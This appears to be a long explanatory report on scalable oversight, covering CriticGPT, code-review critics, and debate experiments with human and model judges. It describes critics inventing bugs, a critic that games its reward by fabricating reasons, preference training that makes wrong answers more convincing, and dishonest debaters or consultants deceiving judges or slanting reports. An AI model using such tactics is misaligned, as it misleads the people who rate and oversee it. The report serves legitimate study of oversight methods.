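Tampering gives raters a known bug to look for when they compare critiques. On ordinary code, they may not know whether an obscure complaint is right, or whether every critique has missed the most important bug. The contractor who inserted the bug then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it included the inserted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contained trivial complaints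 or invented problems, and how good it was overall. Raters agreed much more about whether a critique included a known bug than about its overall quality.

The researchers then trained the critic with the usual preference-training steps, using the contractors' overall scores to train the reward model. When they trained critics only on critiques of unmodified answers, those critics did much worse in automated tests on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs.

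### Force Sampling Beam Search

When CriticGPT is in use, a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search decides how long its critique should be. It works as follows:

1. The procedure inserts the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick a part of the answer and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the procedure keeps the best two.
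3. The procedure inserts the marker again at the end of each surviving critique, and the critic writes four continuations of each, making eight new candidates. The reward model again selects the best two.
4. After three of these further rounds, the procedure compares all the candidates from every round.

The first round produces 4 candidates and the next three produce 8 each, so the total is

4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28

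The procedure then selects the critique with the highest value of

reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a reward model score of 1.0, while another quotes five and scores 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1 per quoted passage, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique is selected. With a modifier of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the longer one is selected. A developer can therefore get longer or shorter critiques without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave averages of two to five quoted passages, and used the one that averaged four as their standard version.

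### What CriticGPT achieved

McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on inserted bugs, which were added to the code deliberately, and on detected bugs, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes that a rater had already noticed and described during normal work. For comparison, they had contractors review the same code without help. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example.

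Critic models caught substantially more inserted bugs than the paid reviewers did, and so did even ordinary ChatGPT when prompted for a critique. The researchers concluded from the reviews that people did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. Some reviewers also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard. A team of specialists might have done better, but these reviewers came from the same pool of contractors that produced ChatGPT's training data.

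On detected bugs, raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's in 63% of comparisons with human reviewers' critiques and 63% of comparisons with ordinary ChatGPT's. These figures don't show how often the critiques were correct, because raters often disagree about which of two critiques is better.

Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs. Extrapolating this trend, the researchers estimated that ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match CriticGPT without the search procedure. They call this extrapolation naive, and it applies only to inserted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on. On detected bugs, the version without search was less comprehensive than the production ChatGPT, partly because it had learned to ignore types of error that were rare in its training data. It was still more accurate and comprehensive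 than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, so training on inserted bugs carried over to some extent.

In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT without search on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When people re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%.

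The two percentages describe different groups of answers, since the 24% covers only those that the critic had flagged. Some of the difference may come from the critic picking out worse answers, which is useful in itself. Some may come from people noticing faults they would otherwise have missed, and some from people believing critiques that were wrong. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The 24% figure also means that in about three quarters of the flagged answers, the reviewer did not find a problem that serious.

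### Catching bugs and inventing them

A critic's recall is the share of real faults that it reports, and its precision is the share of its reported faults that are real. A critic that makes more comments has more chances both to mention the real bug and to invent one. McAleese and colleagues found that critics which invented more bugs also tended to catch more of the real ones. Changing the length modifier moved CriticGPT along this trade-off between recall and precision, but the researchers didn't know which setting would give the best data for preference training. Finding out would require a separate round of data collection and training for each setting.

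Human reviewers invented far fewer bugs and made fewer trivial complaints than any of the critic models. CriticGPT did better than ChatGPT, though its rate was still high. The researchers also tested teams, in which a contractor started with CriticGPT's comments and could edit them. The teams covered about as many serious problems as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer bugs, a better combination than CriticGPT achieved alone at any setting.

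Teams of contractors and the critic did not catch more bugs than the critic did alone. Contractors often kept or deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own, so they mostly filtered its output. This filtering is useful, but it can't recover bugs that the critic missed.

A controlled experiment with 29 developers suggests that a critic's list of problems may discourage people from looking elsewhere in the code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted flaws in 12 small programs and had developers review them either from scratch or starting from a review by GPT-4. The GPT-4 reviews contained 42% of the planted flaws on average. Developers who started from these reviews found a median of 50%, the same as those who worked alone. They reported more problems in total, but the additional ones were mostly minor.

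Their comments also clustered around the places GPT-4 had mentioned. Reviews written from scratch covered 484 different lines across all the programs, compared with 371 for reviews that began with GPT-4's comments. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people an automated review only after they have finished their own. People in the CriticGPT teams saw the model's critique first, which may be one reason they added so little.

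### How false alarms affect a rater

The harm from false alarms depends on how many answers are wrong. In a hypothetical example, a critic reports a serious fault in 80% of wrong answers and, mistakenly, in 20% of right ones. A rater working alone accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The table shows the results for 100 answers from a weak model and 100 from a better one.

| | 40 wrong answers | 10 wrong answers |
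|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 32 | 8 |
| False alarms | 12 | 18 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 73% | 31% |
| Rater's mistakes working alone | 30 | 15 |
| Mistakes if the rater believes every alarm | 20 | 20 |
| Mistakes if the rater checks every alarm | 20 | 10 |

In the last row, the rater checks each alarm and rejects the answer only if the check confirms it. Checking removes two thirds of the false alarms and a quarter of the real ones. Believing every alarm helps with the weak model but does harm with the better one, even though the critic is equally good in both cases. With the better model, it still reduces the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts from 60% to 20%, but it also makes the rater reject 18 right answers. A developer who tracked only the false positive rate would not notice those rejections.

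Raters sometimes believe false alarms. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that some raters labelled answers wrongly after seeing bugs that CriticGPT had invented. What a critic shows raters also seems to affect their judgements. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict, and different groups of raters saw different parts of its work.

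The researchers focused on 280 sentences where the assistant was unsure and was less accurate than people working alone. Showing raters its evidence, reasoning and verdict made them much more accurate when the assistant was right and significantly less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not reliably improve. Showing only the search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences the assistant had judged correctly and did not lower it on the others. A critique is more like a verdict with reasons than a list of quotations, so a critic might mislead less if it gave raters something they could check directly, such as an input that makes the program fail.

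After the raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75% to 83%, and showing them the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer who tests a critic with inexperienced raters could easily overestimate how much it helps experienced ones.

### Code review since CriticGPT

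OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use by programmers, who can ignore a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. They wanted comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranging this shows that a comment is worth making only if its chance of being correct is greater than

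(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

If we count the harm from a real bug as 10 units, the effort of checking an alarm as 1 and the added harm from a false alarm as 2, the threshold is 3/12, or 25%. In the example above, the alarms for the better model would barely pass. If that model improved until only 5 answers in 100 were wrong, only 4 alarms in 23 would be real, about 17%, and the critic would do more harm than good.

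Unlike CriticGPT, this reviewer can search a whole code repository and run programs, which helped it catch more serious problems with fewer false alarms. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day outside OpenAI. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 53% of its comments. That figure is some evidence that the comments are useful, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

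Newer benchmarks still show a trade-off between recall and precision. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports tests on 200 proposed code changes. One AI agent wrote 4,580 comments, with 29% recall and 7% precision, while the best version of the *OpenCodeReview* tool had 20% recall and 34% precision. Combining reviews from different models helps, but in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) the combined reviews found only 57% of the errors that another model had planted.

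Critics also seem much weaker where no external check exists. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Three AI reviewers found only 5 to 7% of the human reviewers' concerns about checkable matters such as outdated facts. The best of them found 2.2% of the concerns about whether an instruction should exist. Authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three missed, so these were not all trivial.

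### Critics that advise models

Much recent work gives the critique to another model instead of a human rater. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a critic trained in two stages of reinforcement learning to assess answers and help a model revise them. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of problems from a mathematics competition criticised the work of one that solved 72%, and the stronger model's score rose to 75%. This suggests that a critic can be less capable than the model it criticises, but a higher score on problems with known answers is weak evidence that a person can tell a sound critique from a merely persuasive one.

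Critique models can also be fooled by the answers they read. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to approve wrong solutions and give misleading feedback when they had no correct solution for comparison. The researchers supplied one when creating the training data, which is possible in mathematics but not for many of the tasks where developers depend on raters.

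Rewarding a critic only for its verdict creates another problem. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic to find gaps in mathematical proofs and score them. The critic could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the reasons. The team therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and made its assessment part of the critic's reward. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because the checking model produced these quality figures, some of the improvement could come from the critic learning to write what that model rates highly.

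### Do critics catch misleading errors?

Preference training favours errors that raters accept, while tampering favours bugs that an existing critic sometimes misses, and these may not be the same errors. In tampering, someone also adds a bug at a known place in an existing answer, whereas Wen and colleagues found that preference training made whole programs harder to follow. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread across many lines, which may be hard to point out in one comment.

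CriticGPT's success on detected bugs only partly addresses this concern. These bugs were natural errors from ChatGPT, a preference-trained model, but the test included only errors that a rater had already noticed, so it excluded any that had misled their rater. The detected bugs were also less severe and easier for people to find than the inserted ones.

The "flawless" answers come closer to being examples of misleading behaviour, because a rater had approved each of them. But the rater may have been careless or unfamiliar with the subject. To show that an answer was misleading, researchers would need evidence that its presentation caused the approval.

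In the most relevant test, McAleese and colleagues showed contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, one correct and one incorrect, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help. The researchers suspect this was because they had sampled many solutions to get these pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each. They used an early critic without the search procedure, so a current one might do better. The test is relevant because people had trouble seeing the errors, although the errors came from hard problems and repeated sampling rather than from training against raters.

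Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer less and less computing power and measured how many known bugs it still found. Its recall was lower on code written by OpenAI's Codex model than on code written by people, and it fell faster as computing power decreased. This could mean that models' errors are harder to spot, but the two sets of code may have differed in other ways. The reviewer and Codex also shared the same underlying model, which may give them similar blind spots. In everyday use, the researchers judged the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code.

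No one appears to have published a test of whether critics catch errors that preference training has made more convincing. Such a test could use the models from Wen and colleagues' experiment. Researchers would take questions that a model got wrong both before and after preference training, run a critic on both sets of answers, and see whether its recall is lower on the later set. They would also include correct answers to measure false alarms, and have raters judge everything with and without the critic. If the critic's recall did not fall but unaided raters did worse on the later answers, that would be good evidence that the critic can catch errors that preference training makes harder for people to notice.

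The result might differ between the two tasks. An invented quotation is easy to expose if the critic can search the passage, and a critic that can run code could try larger inputs than a hurried rater would. A real quotation taken out of context would be harder to expose, as would a fault that runs through a tangled program. Without access to the whole passage, the critic could check quotations no better than the reward models in the original experiment could.

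Researchers also know little about what happens when critics are used in training. McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on ratings made with CriticGPT's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the training data, but acknowledged that critics could introduce their own biases. Shao and colleagues did use a critic in training. Experts labelled some of the proofs with the help of the critic's analyses. The critic was trained on those labels and then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. Shao and colleagues did not train a comparison model on labels made without the critic's help, so their results do not show how much that help contributed.

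## Debate before a judge who cannot read the source

When a rater reads a critic's list of faults, nobody else is there to object if the critic invents a fault that the rater can't check. In debate, two experts defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments, and a less informed judge decides who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018), for questions too hard for people to judge directly.

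### The claim behind debate

The original debate game is zero-sum. Two models see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which model said the most true and useful things. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a liar will usually lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, so training models to win should make them honest. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

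"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of objections until it reaches a statement the judge can assess, so the judge doesn't have to compare every destination or hear every argument.

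In the same way, a judge can supervise a calculation far too long to check. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below about a million, and Bob says she is wrong. She then has to state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong too, and Bob picks that half. After 20 halvings a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice's total is right and she keeps answering truthfully, Bob never has a wrong count to pick.

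In complexity theory, a judge limited to short calculations can settle any problem in NP by checking answers. The same judge can settle any problem in the larger class PSPACE by watching perfectly played debates. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real debaters don't play perfectly.

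The honest debater also has to be able to find the lie. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the original theory allowed the honest side an exponential amount of computation, and presents protocols in which a feasible amount is enough. Another difficulty is the obfuscated argument, a long chain of steps whose conclusion both debaters know is false, although neither can say which step is wrong. In classic debate, a dishonest debater can use one to force a draw (*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, 2025).

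Newer protocols are designed to make obfuscated arguments lose. In one, a debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the opponent assigns each a probability. This protocol guarantees only that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which may be hard to find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol with the stronger guarantee that following the rules honestly and correctly is the best strategy, whatever the opponent does.

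Debaters can also mislead a judge by choosing which facts to reveal. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simple model in which debaters take turns revealing facts. They ignore outright lies because debaters gain nothing by lying if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test and punish it. If each debater can reveal N facts and the answer depends on no more than N, the honest debater can reveal everything relevant and win. If the answer depends on more than N facts, the honest debater is no longer guaranteed to win. For example, seeing only nine of ten switches doesn't help a judge decide whether an odd number of the ten are on.

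Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that, even when the verdict is correct, a debater can slant its reports slightly, still win, and gradually convey information about a matter the judge never asked about.

### Why experimenters hide the passage

A realistic test of debate would need debaters who are more capable than the judge, on questions whose answers the researchers already know. Such debaters barely existed in 2018, so Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters more knowledge than the judge instead of greater ability. The debaters can see a source of information that the judge cannot, which is known as information asymmetry.

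Irving and colleagues first tried this with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and one of them had to argue for a wrong digit. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small image classifier. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won on 88.9% of images, but only 74.4% if the dishonest side didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance. Neither side could fake a pixel, which Irving and colleagues consider essential because a debate about the result of a coin toss is useless if the coin stays hidden.

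In later experiments, the hidden source is usually a story from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. If judges could read the story or already knew the subject, they could ignore the debate, and a correct verdict would be weak evidence that debate works. Fiction makes outside knowledge nearly useless. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still used this arrangement. Hiding the text matters a great deal to the results. According to the review of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), debate without hidden text has not consistently beaten judges who answer alone.

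Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one assigned answer. The answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a worst-case version of preference training. In both, a person evaluates the output of a more knowledgeable expert without hearing from an equally informed opponent. Preference training may produce persuasive arguments for wrong answers as a side effect, whereas in consultancy the expert has to make them whenever the assigned answer is wrong. Consultancy is therefore a stress test, and it doesn't measure how often an ordinary model misleads its raters.

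### Short debates that did not help

The first debate experiments on QuALITY with human judges had negative results. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and it was five times larger if the answer was wrong.

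The judges were 194 online workers who could open the whole story, but only for 90 seconds. On questions where the wrong option had tempted both hurried and careful readers, they chose correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% when they also had the extracts. Adding the arguments did not help further, and accuracy was 71.7%. In a follow-up survey, about a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

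The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so the team added a round of rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts, and 72.2% of the time when they also saw the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance. When the payment scheme encouraged judges to abstain if unsure, they gave wrong answers about 13 to 14% of the time with or without arguments.

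Michael and colleagues suggest several explanations for the negative results. Judges may have learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments. They also couldn't question the debaters, who knew the exchange would end after one rebuttal and so could make claims they would never have to defend. These explanations are reasonable, but the results still matter for preference training because the raters in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues could also see the passage for a few minutes. In that respect they were more like these judges than like judges who see nothing.

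### Longer debates between people

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judge, who decided how long the debate continued. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with experience in Jewish legal reasoning.

The questions came from QuALITY-HARD, where most readers answer wrongly if they have 45 seconds to look at the story, but everyone answers correctly with unlimited time. The stories were all science fiction and averaged about 27,700 characters in length. Judges initially had little basis for choosing an answer, and in 91% of debates they started by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

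Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, then took turns replying. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be verified quotation. The software highlighted these quotations so that the judge knew they matched the story word for word. A round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. After each round, the judge gave an updated probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge could also comment or ask questions. Consultants had twice the space per turn, so the limit per round was the same in both formats.

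Judges competed for the highest average score, calculated as

judge's score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who ends at p = 0.8 after two continuations scores −0.32 − 0.10, or about −0.42. If the judge had given 0.8 to the wrong answer instead, p would be 0.2 and the score about −2.42.

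The logarithm rewards judges for reporting what they believe. Before the length penalty, a judge who is 80% sure scores −0.72 on average by reporting 80% and −0.92 by reporting 95%. The penalty discourages judges from prolonging the debate until the debaters have quoted most of the story. It is small enough that a judge who is 90% sure should still continue if another round would raise their confidence to 92%.

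Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as debater and consultant, with people as judges throughout.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Average judge's score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

Judges were right more often after human debates than after human consultancies (p = 0.04). The debates were also 68% as long and revealed less of the story, on average 3.5% compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have reached only about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

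Three of the average scores are below −1, the score a judge would get by answering 50% and stopping immediately. Judges can be right three quarters of the time and still score this badly because the scoring penalises confident mistakes heavily. A judge who gives the correct answer a probability of only 5% loses 4.3 points.

With GPT-4, debate and consultancy did not differ significantly, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at both roles. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 succeeded only 13% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, and judges did worse when it argued for the right one. As a debater, it often repeated quotations and engaged poorly with its opponent.

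Michael and colleagues conclude that as experts become more skilled, debate gets more accurate and consultancy less so. Debate was 78% accurate with GPT-4 and 84% with human experts, while consultancy fell from 80% to 74%. But neither change was statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than skill.

The researchers also read the sessions in which judges chose wrongly. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Better honest debaters should miss less evidence, while better dishonest consultants should hide more of it. This supports the researchers' conclusion, although they acknowledge that a dishonest debater would improve too. Each percentage is based on only about 25 mistakes.

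In a third of the debates the judge got wrong, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, leaving the debaters no chance to answer. A rule requiring one more round could prevent this.

Debates began in February 2023, but the team developed the consultancy baseline only in June, when a somewhat different group was taking part. This timing weakens the main comparison, though the result was still just significant (p = 0.0487) after adjustment for differences between judges.

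### Debates between models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the experts and both people and models as judges. The experts in the main comparison were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of an argument, and another copy that could not see the story picked the most persuasive one. Sessions lasted three rounds and transcripts had at most 900 words. The 21 human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

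| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The first column is the naive baseline, where the judge sees no arguments. People did better than chance even then, so the wording of some questions must have hinted at the answer. A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between the naive baseline and reading the story.

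Human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, whether they only read a finished transcript or could ask questions during the exchange. Judges of debates were no more accurate when they could ask questions. This weakens one explanation for the earlier negative results, that judges needed to interact with the debaters.

The results also differ from the earlier ones with GPT-4. A better model and the selection of persuasive arguments may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Khan and colleagues' first trial used an older GPT-4 as the experts, without selecting for persuasive arguments, and debate still beat consultancy. The two teams also used different prompts, lengths and questions.

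### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues measured an expert's persuasiveness by assigning it each side in turn and averaging how often judges chose its answer. This measure doesn't require knowing which answer is correct, so a developer could use it where no answer key exists. The researchers ranked 20 versions of the debaters in a tournament, then had each version debate a copy of itself. The judge was right more often when the debaters were more persuasive, whereas more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

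Some simple arithmetic shows why the two can move in opposite directions. If a consultant convinces the judge with probability c when arguing for the right answer and w when arguing for the wrong one, then

persuasiveness = (c + w) / 2

judge accuracy = (c + 1 − w) / 2

Suppose a consultant argues for the correct answer half the time and a wrong answer the other half. A developer then makes it more persuasive, raising the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers (c) from 80% to 90% and wrong answers (w) from 30% to 60%. The consultant's persuasiveness rises from 55% to 75%, but the judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 65%. If the consultant always convinced the judge, the judge would be right only half the time.

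In a debate between two copies of a model, skills that work equally well for either answer cancel out. Accuracy then depends on how much easier the correct answer is to defend. Khan and colleagues express this advantage in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time. They found that the correct side's advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive.

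The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that growth, which could differ for other questions or models. All the debaters had gone through preference training, which tends to make models better at arguing for correct answers. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. They also selected among arguments instead of training the debaters to win, so the debaters were under fairly weak pressure to find new ways of fooling the judge.

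Judges can become more accurate as consultants become more skilful. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports this for settings where experts had only one turn.

### What the results depend on

Verified quotations seem to account for much of debate's success. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, debaters marked their quotations, a program checked whether the words appeared in the story, and judges were told to trust only the quotations that passed. A model judge was less accurate with the arguments alone than with both arguments and quotations, and most accurate with the quotations alone. Parrish and colleagues similarly found that extracts helped and arguments did not. Of the 16 human judges who completed a survey in the Khan experiments, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations.

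Without this check, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is true, and the honest debater could do little except deny it. But quotations alone are not enough. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, yet their judges were less accurate. A dishonest consultant can quote accurately and leave out the passage that decides the question. Khan and colleagues also noted that in 26% of mistaken debates, the answer was hard to establish with a few quotations.

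An opponent who knows the text can supply what the other side leaves out, so the judge also learns something when the opponent doesn't challenge a claim. In a made-up example, a judge thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true. The opponent exposes 80% of false claims and wrongly discredits 10% of true ones. If the claim goes unchallenged, the chance that it is true rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), about 82%. If the opponent hardly knows the text and exposes only 30% of false claims, the chance rises only to about 56%. In consultancy there is no opponent, so the judge learns nothing from the lack of a challenge.

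Part of debate's benefit could come from the judge seeing evidence for both answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tests this with double consultancy, where the judge sees two consultants' separate arguments for opposite answers. When each consultant gets one turn, this looks the same to the judge as a debate. Models trained to debate still led to more accurate verdicts than models trained as consultants, so training against an opponent apparently improved the arguments.

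These experiments also guarantee that one side has the correct answer. In the original proposal, models choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Two copies of a model could then choose the same wrong answer, and neither would have a reason to expose the mistake.

Comparisons between debate and consultancy favour debate when consultants argue for right and wrong answers equally often. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants were honest, they must have convinced the judge about 88% of the time, since the judge's overall accuracy was 74%.

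Suppose that an expert is right on 90 questions out of 100 and judges behave as they did in the experiment. Consultancy judges would accept 4 of the 10 wrong answers and reject about 11 of the 90 right ones, making 15 mistakes. Debate judges, who were wrong 16% of the time, would accept about 2 wrong answers and reject about 14 right ones, making 16 mistakes. Someone who always believed the expert would make only 10.

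These figures are not predictions, because real judges would probably become more trusting if they knew the expert was usually right. But they show that debate's ten-point lead in accuracy could disappear when the expert is mostly reliable. In the example, debate still has a lower false positive rate, 16% instead of 40%, which could be valuable in preference training.

### A judge without the passage and a reward model without it

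Wen and colleagues compared their reward model, which never saw the story, to the judges in debate experiments, but the similarity is superficial. Debate researchers hide the passage from the judge and supply other aids to test whether these can replace reading it. The reward model had no quotation checker and no opposing debater.

Invented figures about open-access journals persuaded one of the human raters. In a debate with verified quotations, the checker would not mark them as verified, and the opponent could point out that the passage contains no such figures. A genuine fragment taken out of context would pass the checker, but the opponent could quote the sentences around it. The reward model's position was closer to that of a judge in consultancy without verified quotations, where making the expert more persuasive is especially likely to reward good arguments for wrong answers.

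The experts also differ in how much of the story they can read. Debaters and consultants always have all of it, so an honest one can find the evidence for the right answer. Wen and colleagues' reading model had only a heavily shortened version, and an opponent with the same text could seldom have exposed a wrong answer.

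## Debate when the judge holds prior beliefs and no text is hidden

A capable model's advantage over its rater usually comes from knowing more or reasoning better, rather than from access to hidden text, such as a story that only the debaters can read. The rater can therefore see the whole program or proof and still miss a mistake. Raters also have their own opinions about the question and about how far to trust the model. Debate has been less successful in experiments where nothing is hidden, and the results depend heavily on who judges and what researchers compare debate with.

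### Weak model judges on many tasks

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on nine sets of questions, with 128 questions from each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. In three of the sets, the debaters and consultant had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images, the judge saw everything they saw.

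Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of task, but the consultant argued for a wrong answer half the time, and Kenton and colleagues concede that such an adviser is easy to beat. A judge answering the question alone is a harder baseline, and debate mostly did not beat it on the five text-only datasets where no text was hidden.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
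| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Gemma 7B was probably too weak to make use of the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no more capable model to learn from. Debate helped the two judges in between only slightly or not at all. When the experts had an article the judges couldn't see, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but all four did better when they could read the article themselves than they did with debate.

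Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges were at a disadvantage because developers train models to answer questions but seldom to judge debates. Changes to the debate itself made little difference. Three rounds were no better than one, and picking the most persuasive of four arguments did not significantly help. More persuasive debaters made the judge slightly more accurate when there was a hidden article, but there was no clear trend otherwise. The models are now old, so the pattern across judges matters more than any single score.

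### When the expert chooses its own side

In open consultancy, a single expert picks the answer it prefers and argues for it, and the judge decides whether to accept. This is closer to preference training than ordinary consultancy, because a model in training also writes its own answer. Roger introduced the term in 2024 for an expert that developers also train to convince the judge. Later researchers have mostly skipped that training, which should make their version easier to beat. Open debate adds an opponent who defends the other answer.

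In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the expert chose correctly on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden. Judges in open consultancy usually accepted its wrong answers, while judges in open debate rejected them much more often. But the opponent in debate also persuaded some judges to reject correct answers. Overall, judges were no more accurate in open debate than in open consultancy, and weaker judges were less accurate.

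An opponent is worth less when the expert is usually right. Let e be the share of the expert's answers that are wrong, g the judge's gain in accuracy on those answers when an opponent joins in, and l the loss on the right answers. Adding the opponent raises overall accuracy only if

e × g > (1 − e) × l

If the expert is wrong half the time, the gain only has to be larger than the loss. If it is wrong 16% of the time, as it was here, the gain has to be more than five times the loss.

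### People who know the model is usually right

Human judges in open consultancy face an extra difficulty because they have good reason to trust the expert. Automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it, can lead a judge to believe the model. Confirmation bias, the more general tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs, can then make that belief hard to shift.

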